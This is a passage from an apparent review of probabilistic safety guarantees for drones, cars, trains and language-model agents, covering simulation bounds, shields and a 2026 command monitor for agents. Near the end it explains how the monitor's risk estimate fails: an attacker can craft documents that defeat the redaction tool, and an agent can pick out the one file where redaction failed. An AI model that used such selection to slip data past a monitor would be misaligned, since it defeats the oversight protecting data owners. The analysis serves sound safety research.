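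Limiting the ratio between how often each situation occurs in reality and in the program gives a better result. If no situation is more than three times as common in reality as in the program, the real failure rate is at most three times the simulated one. The upper limit on the drone's failure rate would then rise from 0.19% to 0.57%. Operators could check such ratios for weather and satellite reception against their own records. But if the program never produces a flock of birds and real flights do meet them, the ratio for birds is infinite, and the test results place no upper limit on how often the drone hits one.

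Even if the frequencies are right, the simulator may respond differently from the world. In the braking example, testing with a simple stand-in for the camera cannot show how a real camera fails. Running more simulations does not fix this, because it only makes the estimate for the simulated system more precise.

Real tests are feasible for bounds this weak. About 112 real drives without a failure, drawn at random from the intended conditions, would support the car's 94.59% bound at the same 99.8% confidence. Supporting the drone's 99.81% bound at its 99.9% confidence would take about 3,600 flights without a failure. The main difficulty is sampling real conditions at random, including snow and lost satellite reception, without endangering anyone.

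The contracts that Vin and colleagues assume without testing can also be false. They treat the radar and laser specifications as certain in good conditions, which cover 35% of the scenarios. If each sensor violated its specification in 1% of those runs, up to 2% of the passes recorded from the proof could be wrong. This would lower the car's bound by at most 0.7 percentage points. A false assumption about the brakes would lower the bound more, because it would affect every run.

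### Logical assumptions and statistical ones

Because a guarantee can fail in so many ways, some researchers doubt that "provable" is the right word. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues wrote that existing work "cannot actually achieve provable guarantees" for systems with learned components. They gave three reasons: the environment is uncertain, the networks are too large, and analysis methods are either not rigorous or not efficient.

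They propose to aim for statistical guarantees instead. Engineers would analyse and test the whole system in a realistic simulation, study the learned components in detail, and use a formal method to carry the statistical results from the components up to the system. The central quantity is the probability that the network gives a wrong answer:

Σ (1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0) × (probability that x occurs in use)

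The sum runs over all possible inputs x. It equals the probability of failure on demand, a measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508.

Feng and colleagues take the opposite view of which assumptions to trust. They object to Gaussian processes because experiments can hardly validate the assumptions, and this objection also applies to the proposal of Bensalem and colleagues. By contrast, an engineer can check a logical assumption, such as a maximum slope, because it has a plain physical meaning.

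The critique by Bensalem and colleagues is strongest against attempts to verify large networks. A shield does not analyse the network, so the network's size does not matter. Their point about uncertain environments does apply to shields, as the fading brakes show, but it applies equally to the statistical alternative, because the formula above depends on the probability of each input occurring in operation. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and they change when the machine moves to another city.

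Feng and colleagues are right about the physical model, because a single good measurement can refute an assumed maximum slope and an engineer knows what to measure. Their argument is weaker for sensor noise, because the claim that sensor errors are normally distributed out to 5.2 standard deviations is itself statistical and takes 30 million readings to check.

In either approach, the least certain assumption largely determines the risk bound. Suppose that one train in a thousand leaves the workshop with weaker brakes than the model requires. For a train picked at random from the fleet, the risk on a journey could be as high as 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁷, and a stricter safety budget would make almost no difference. ScenicProver lets users enter a probability like this for the brakes. The shield's theorem doesn't include one, so the designer has to add it by hand.

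### Agents built on language models

Some AI agents use a language model to carry out instructions by running commands, editing files and sending email. Two papers from 2026 try to bound the risks of such agents, although no equations of motion describe what an agent can do and no sensor specification describes its errors.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each command before an agent runs it, much as a shield checks each action. Logical rules describe how commands move sensitive data. For example, a copy of a sensitive file is sensitive, and a file that combines two others is sensitive if either is. The monitor uses these rules to calculate the highest possible probability that the command would break a security policy, and blocks the command if that probability is too high.

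In one example, an agent redacts file A, joins the result to file B and sends the combined file to an outside company. A classifier gives a 90% chance that A contains sensitive data and a 20% chance that B does. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events were independent, the chance of a leak would be

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 27.2%

The monitor uses the worst case instead of assuming independence. In the worst case, redaction fails only when A is sensitive, and never when B is sensitive, so the chance of a leak is 10% + 20% = 30%. If company policy blocks any command with a leak chance of 30% or more, the monitor stops this one, while a calculation that assumed independence would allow it.

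The difference grows when a system relies on repeated checks. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice and each run fails with probability p, both runs would fail with probability p² if the failures were independent. But if the tool misses a name once, it will probably miss it again, so the risk stays close to p.

Finding the exact worst case requires considering every combination of true and false facts, and 50 facts have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs, which takes a table with 1,326 entries for 50 facts. They prove that the result is never below the true worst case, but it can be higher, in which case the monitor may block harmless commands.

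The failure rates come from tests on sample data, analyzed with the Clopper-Pearson method, which ScenicProver also uses. For example, 29 trials without a failure would support a failure rate below 10% at 95% confidence. The sample has to resemble the files the agent will encounter.

**Attackers must not be able to change these rates.** Solko-Breslin and colleagues state this assumption but do not test it. They suggest it may hold if the tools receive only trusted input or can withstand manipulation. If an attacker could write documents that always defeat the redaction tool, the worst case in the example would rise from 30% to 100%.

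An agent that sees a tool's output creates the same problem as a controller that shares a sensor with the estimator. Suppose an agent redacts ten sensitive files, reads the results and sends one in which a name is still visible. The monitor calculates a 10% risk for that file. But if the failures are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten files still contains a name, and the agent has picked out such a file. Neither trusted input nor a robust tool prevents the agent from selecting files this way.

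*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate contracts for three questions: whether a plan follows the user's intentions and the rules, whether the system is approved for its current surroundings, and whether each movement is physically safe. Its example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. If each layer meets its contract with probability 99%, the union bound gives a probability of at least 97% that all three do, however their failures are correlated.

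They also publish a formula meant to improve this bound by adding the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. It is wrong when all three can fail at once. Suppose one faulty language model serves all three layers, and in 1% of runs it makes them all fail. The true probability of a safe run is 99%, but the formula gives 97% + 3 × 1% = 100%. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, which here is 99%.

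The 2026 paper does not give measured probabilities for a real agent, and Bensalem and colleagues explain why these are hard to get. Each step of an agent depends on everything that came before, so the steps are not independent trials. A new version of the language model also requires new measurements. They call ScenicProver the closest available blueprint, but say nobody has yet extended it to agents whose behaviour changes in this way.

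Some researchers want contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly false, instead of disappearing entirely. Researchers can already measure how far a system is from meeting a requirement on speed or distance. No suitable measure exists for plans written in ordinary language, because changing one word can leave the meaning intact or reverse it.

The bounds for physical systems and for language-model agents are not comparable, as three examples show:

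| Bound | What it covers | What it allows for | Main evidence behind the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield: at most 10⁻⁷ | A run of any length | Any agent and any movement in the plant model | An assumed noise distribution |
| ScenicProver: at least 99.81% | One simulated drone flight | The mix of conditions in the scenario program | Simulation tests and a proof from assumed sensor limits |
| Tool monitor: at most 30% | One command, given what the agent has done so far | Any correlation between the failures | Classifier scores and measured failure rates |

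The 30% comes from made-up inputs, so it does not measure how risky real agents are. A monitor with more accurate tools would produce a smaller number, but that number would still be valid only if attackers could not influence the tools' failure rates. The nearest equivalent for a train would be a sensor whose noise an opponent can choose, which the shield's probability bound does not cover either.
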